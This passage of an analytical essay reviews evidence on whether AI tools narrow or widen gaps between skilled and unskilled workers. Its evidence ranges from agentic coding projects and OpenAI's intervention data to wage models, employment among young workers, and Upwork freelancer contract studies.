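This favours the second prediction, because a few hours of planning shaped hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Sumner also had unusual expertise, since he had written the first version of Bun himself and translated a similar program by hand. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

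But nobody gave the same model and tests to a less experienced engineer. Sumner says he avoided instructions that simply told the agents to rewrite Bun and not make any mistakes, and we don't know how far they would have got with one. He also works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, and companies have more reason to publicize a success like this than a failure.

### How often agents still need help

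*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This figure covers roughly the six months before the September report. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both easier and harder tasks. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

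The rising success rates fit the first prediction, because agents became better at tasks of a given size. But agents needed more steering on more complex tasks, and researchers were also giving them longer tasks. If this continues, people may intervene in week-long tasks instead of today's four-hour ones.

An intervention doesn't necessarily take much skill, though. A researcher might just restart a stuck agent, or might notice that an experiment can't answer the question. OpenAI doesn't say how often each happened, or how many tasks would have succeeded without help. It also used an AI system to judge the outcomes and left out tasks with uncertain results.

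### What a repeated measurement would have to show

None of this evidence tracks the gap between skilled and unskilled operators from one model to the next. Anthropic's Claude Code data, in which novices succeeded less often than others, cover only seven months. He et al. tried to separate the effects of three model releases and couldn't. When they tested a made-up release dated August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, probably because developers were using AI more every month anyway.

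A better study would sort operators by skill beforehand, then randomly assign them to an older or a newer model during the same weeks, so that the effect of practice wouldn't be mistaken for an improvement in the tool. The researchers would need to repeat this with several generations of models, because Benzell and Myers show that a gap can close with one improvement and reopen with the next.

They would also need two sets of tasks. The first set would stay equally difficult throughout. If skill is becoming less important for existing work, the gap in results between more and less skilled operators should shrink on these tasks, in both points and percentages, and not just because everyone reaches the maximum score. The second set would expand to include the largest projects each new model could plausibly finish. For the first prediction to hold, the gap would have to shrink there too. If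 it stayed the same or grew, people would still need skill, but for different work.

Researchers would have to measure how quickly people finished and also check the quality of the results some time later, since a poor decision about how a program should work may cause no trouble for months. Comparing two models would avoid part of METR's recruitment problem, because nobody would have to work without AI.

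## From output on a task to wages and hiring

An AI tool could close the gap in results between skilled and unskilled operators without bringing their pay closer together. Suppose a support team has ten veterans who each solve 12 problems an hour and ten recruits who each solve 8. With an AI assistant, everyone solves 12. If customers still bring only 200 problems an hour, the company now needs 17 people instead of 20. With the output gap closed, it could raise the recruits' pay to match the veterans', cut the veterans' pay to match the recruits', or leave pay alone and let three recruits go.

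In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Guy Lichtinger accepts that AI helps weaker workers more in most of the experiments, but points out that those experiments gave everyone the same task. In a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner manages clients and plans strategy. If both drafted memos in an experiment, the associate would probably gain more from AI. But at the firm, AI that drafts memos well may reduce the need for associates and barely affect the partner. An experiment in which people are given a tool also can't measure a firm's decision not to hire anyone for the task.

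AI can also change who is able to enter an occupation. Lichtinger says he and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum predicted in a 2026 paper that AI would raise productivity more in occupations that need more expertise. That would widen pay gaps, but AI would also make these occupations easier to enter, and the extra competition would narrow the gaps. He considers it an open question which effect is stronger.

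### A model in which easier tasks narrow pay gaps

In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) try to predict pay when workers can change occupations and learn on the job. In their model, each occupation is a set of tasks, and each task requires certain levels of manual, maths, social, technical and verbal skill.

AI can change a task in three ways. Augmentation makes everyone faster at the task by the same proportion. Automation gives the task to a machine. Simplification lowers the skill the task requires, which helps only people who had less skill than it previously required.

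The model multiplies a worker's productivity on a task by exp(−0.044 × *d*²), where *d* is how many steps the worker falls below the task's requirement on a seven-step skill scale. The table shows the effect of AI lowering that requirement by one step.

| Steps short before AI | Productivity before, compared with no shortfall | Productivity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | none |
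| 1 | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| 2 | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 3 | 67% | 84% | 25% |

Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from the careers of Americans in a long-running survey, then added predictions about AI. In their moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28% and the ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24%. A ratio of 5, for example, would fall to 3.8. The ratio falls by 13% if AI progresses slowly and by 33% if rapidly.

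Inequality falls because of simplification, and would rise slightly without it. Average wages rise mainly because of augmentation, which adds 22%, and automation, which adds 8%. Simplification subtracts about 3%, because people learn less when their work is easier.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton wanted people to stop training radiologists. By 2024, radiologists' employment had grown by 23.2%, compared with 9.8% for the average occupation, but their wages had grown more slowly than average (30.1% versus 36.9%). This fits the model's prediction that simplifying a job lets more people compete for the work, which raises employment and slows wage growth. Other changes in health care could also have produced this pattern.

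### What the wage predictions depend on

Althoff and Reichardt got their figures for simplification by asking several language models how much skill each of 19,530 tasks would require with and without AI. The headline wage results use the answers from one model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models predicted some of the largest reductions for judgment, decision-making and critical thinking. People who think AI amplifies skill would dispute those predictions, because they expect judgment to become more valuable. If an operator needs as much judgment to check a draft as she once needed to write it, AI hasn't reduced the judgment the task requires.

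Job adverts provide some outside support for the ratings. Since 2022, they have used fewer specialist words in occupations where the model predicts more simplification. But employers may be using AI to write the adverts. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) cites research by Wiles and Horton which found that AI drafts make job posts more generic. If AI drafting is most common for office jobs, where the model also predicts a lot of simplification, the adverts could change without any change in the work.

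The estimated 28% rise in wages also assumes that everyone adopts AI at no cost. Althoff and Reichardt used 2024 surveys to estimate that adoption costs about a quarter of a worker's output, with the highest costs for people who learn slowly. With these costs included, average wages rise by only 0.3%, though the wage ratio still falls by 15%. The cost of adoption may well fall, in which case the true figures would lie between these estimates and those that assume no cost.

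The model has no unemployment, so it can't represent the case of the three recruits who lose their jobs. It also counts only wages, leaving out company owners' income. It does address part of Lichtinger's objection, because its workers do different tasks and can move between occupations.

### A model in which pay depends on what firms own

In *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, Chen and Meng (2026) start from the same experiments and show how inequality could grow anyway. In their basic model, AI adds the same amount to everyone's output on a task, which shrinks the proportional gap between workers.

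When AI makes people's work more equal in quality, skill explains less of the difference in their pay, and more of the value goes to the owners of things AI can't supply, such as private data, computing power and networks for reaching customers. A few firms own most of these. Suppose two analysts earn $60 and $40 an hour because one is better at the job. AI makes their reports equally good, and work of that quality now pays $50. But one analyst's firm has data that no competitor can get, which makes its reports far more profitable, and it shares enough of the profit to raise her pay to $80. The pay gap has grown from $20 to $30, and it now comes from the firm's data instead of a difference in skill.

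In Chen and Meng's model, inequality rises if AI is mostly a proprietary technology that works best for firms with scarce assets, and if those firms share their profits with staff. If everyone can buy equally good AI cheaply, inequality can fall instead. Chen and Meng don't claim to know which will happen, and describe their contribution as "the mechanism not a verdict on the sign". When they fitted the model to data, one of their targets was the change in inequality itself, and that target largely determined whether inequality rose or fell in the fitted model.

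Chen and Meng also predict that employers will rely more on formal credentials, though they say nobody had tested this for AI. If AI makes everyone's work samples look alike, a good sample no longer reveals much about the applicant, while a degree still might.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Some employment data fit Lichtinger's concern about junior workers. In an August 2026 update to their research, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They don't see a general loss of jobs, judging by the update's title, which begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

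A 2025 paper by Hosseini and Lichtinger used American résumés and job adverts to compare companies instead of occupations. According to Lichtinger's summary, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed.

This can happen alongside levelling, even though it looks like the opposite. A tool that makes a beginner almost as good as a veteran at drafting memos may also let the veteran draft them without a beginner's help. The result also fits the amplification view, if firms want people who can direct and check the tool and expect beginners to do this badly. Employment figures are consistent with both explanations, which would require different training.

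AI may not be the main cause, either. Firms chose whether to adopt it, and a company that is cutting costs might both buy AI tools and stop recruiting graduates. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* warns that it is often hard to separate the effects of AI from those of such changes in an industry or firm. It also notes that ordinary employment contracts tend to be rigid. An employer that needs fewer people at every level may therefore stop hiring before it dismisses anyone, which would hurt beginners first even if AI affected senior work just as much.

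Whatever the cause, a firm that hires fewer beginners will later have fewer people who learned the work by doing it.

### Who wins freelance contracts

Freelancers don't have long contracts, so changes in what clients want should show up sooner. Siddiq and Zhang studied 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short jobs. These freelancers won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

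For each quarter, the researchers trained a statistical model that used freelancers' self-descriptions, credentials, reputation on the site and posted hourly rates to predict how many contracts each freelancer won. They then measured how much each kind of information raised or lowered the predictions, and whether this changed more after ChatGPT's release in occupations that AI could help with. Translation was the most exposed to AI, and music production was among the least.

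| Most exposed work compared with unexposed work | Whole period after ChatGPT | Final year |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of freelancers with strong profiles over weak ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of expensive freelancers over cheap ones | −3.2% (could be chance) | −7.9% |

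Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as commoditization, meaning that clients increasingly treat freelancers as interchangeable and choose on price. The last row shows that expensive freelancers lost ground. If clients had instead come to see price as a sign of quality, those freelancers should have gained work.

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. The four contributions add up to the predicted number of contracts, so, as the researchers point out, at least one has to fall when demand for translators falls. The contribution of profiles could fall even if clients cared about skill as much as before, because a profile also shows what kind of work someone does. If clients needed fewer translators, "French translator" in a profile would predict fewer contracts.

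The last two rows address the question more directly, because they compare stronger and weaker freelancers, or expensive and cheap ones, within the same range of work. To check these results, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the AI-exposure scores among the 102 types of job 2,000 times. About 35% of the shuffles changed the lead of strong profiles by at least as much as in the real data for the whole period, and about 17% did for the final year. The figure for price was 12%, so each result could easily be chance. Only 4.4% of shuffles for the whole period, and 0.5% for the final year, reduced both leads by as much as in the real data, so the two results together are better evidence than either alone.

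The 7.9% is a reduction in expensive freelancers' lead over cheaper ones. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes it as an increase in contracts won by cheaper freelancers, but they could have lost work too, as long as they lost less than the expensive ones.

### Whether clients pay less for skill

The Upwork study measures who gets hired, so it doesn't establish whether clients now pay less for skill. The posted rates come from a single snapshot in March 2026, and 61% of the contracts were for a fixed price. The researchers had the hourly rates clients paid on some contracts, but used them only to check that the snapshot was a reasonable guide to earlier prices. An experienced copywriter could lose income by winning fewer jobs at the same rate or by cutting her rate to keep winning them, but clients would be paying less for her skill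 only in the second case.

Competition among freelancers may also explain some of the pattern. Knowledge at Wharton describes research by Manav Raj, Shun Yiu and Robert Seamans on 312,143 freelancers, which found that many people joined a leading platform after ChatGPT's release. More competition could lead clients to choose cheaper offers even if they valued experience as much as before. Siddiq and Zhang included only people who had won a contract in 2022, so their data would show work that went to these newcomers only as a loss to existing freelancers.

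Studies of freelancers also disagree about which signs of skill still count. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that an AI writing tool made cover letters less informative, and that employers responded by giving more weight to applicants' past work on the platform. Siddiq and Zhang found that reputation, which includes past work, lost about as much importance as self-description. Both could be right, since the first study covered only six months and looked at how employers chose among applicants. Siddiq and Zhang's result for credentials also goes against Chen and Meng's prediction that employers would rely on credentials more. However, a client who needs a leaflet translated has less reason to care about degrees than a firm hiring someone for years.

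### What employers seem to be paying for

Some clients appear to pay more for people who combine AI with knowledge of their field. According to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), Upwork reported that freelancers doing AI work earned over 40% more per hour than others. Kelly Monahan, who runs Upwork's research institute, said the growth in earnings typically came from people who already had experience in their field, such as graphic designers who now use image generators.

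But these are different people doing different work. A machine-learning specialist would probably have earned more than the average freelancer even without generative AI, so the 40% doesn't measure what anyone gains by learning to use it. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) found substantially higher budgets for AI-related projects on Upwork, but a larger budget may pay for more hours rather than a higher hourly rate. The paper relates its results to other evidence that AI has affected hiring more than wages.

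If employers pay for skill with AI, the effect on inequality depends on how many people have that skill. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models a workplace where people need special expertise to use AI well. In this model, better AI tends to widen pay gaps, but when more people have the expertise, the gaps widen less and productivity rises more. That would be a reason to train many operators instead of competing to hire a few.

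To find out what employers are paying for, researchers would need to follow the same people on the same tasks and record their skill, AI use and pay. Chen and Meng say that large-scale data on individual tasks within occupations don't yet exist. Without such data, researchers can't tell why a firm keeps paying a senior employee her salary while it stops hiring juniors. The firm may be paying for her judgment or her contacts, or it may just find it easier not to recruit than to dismiss her.
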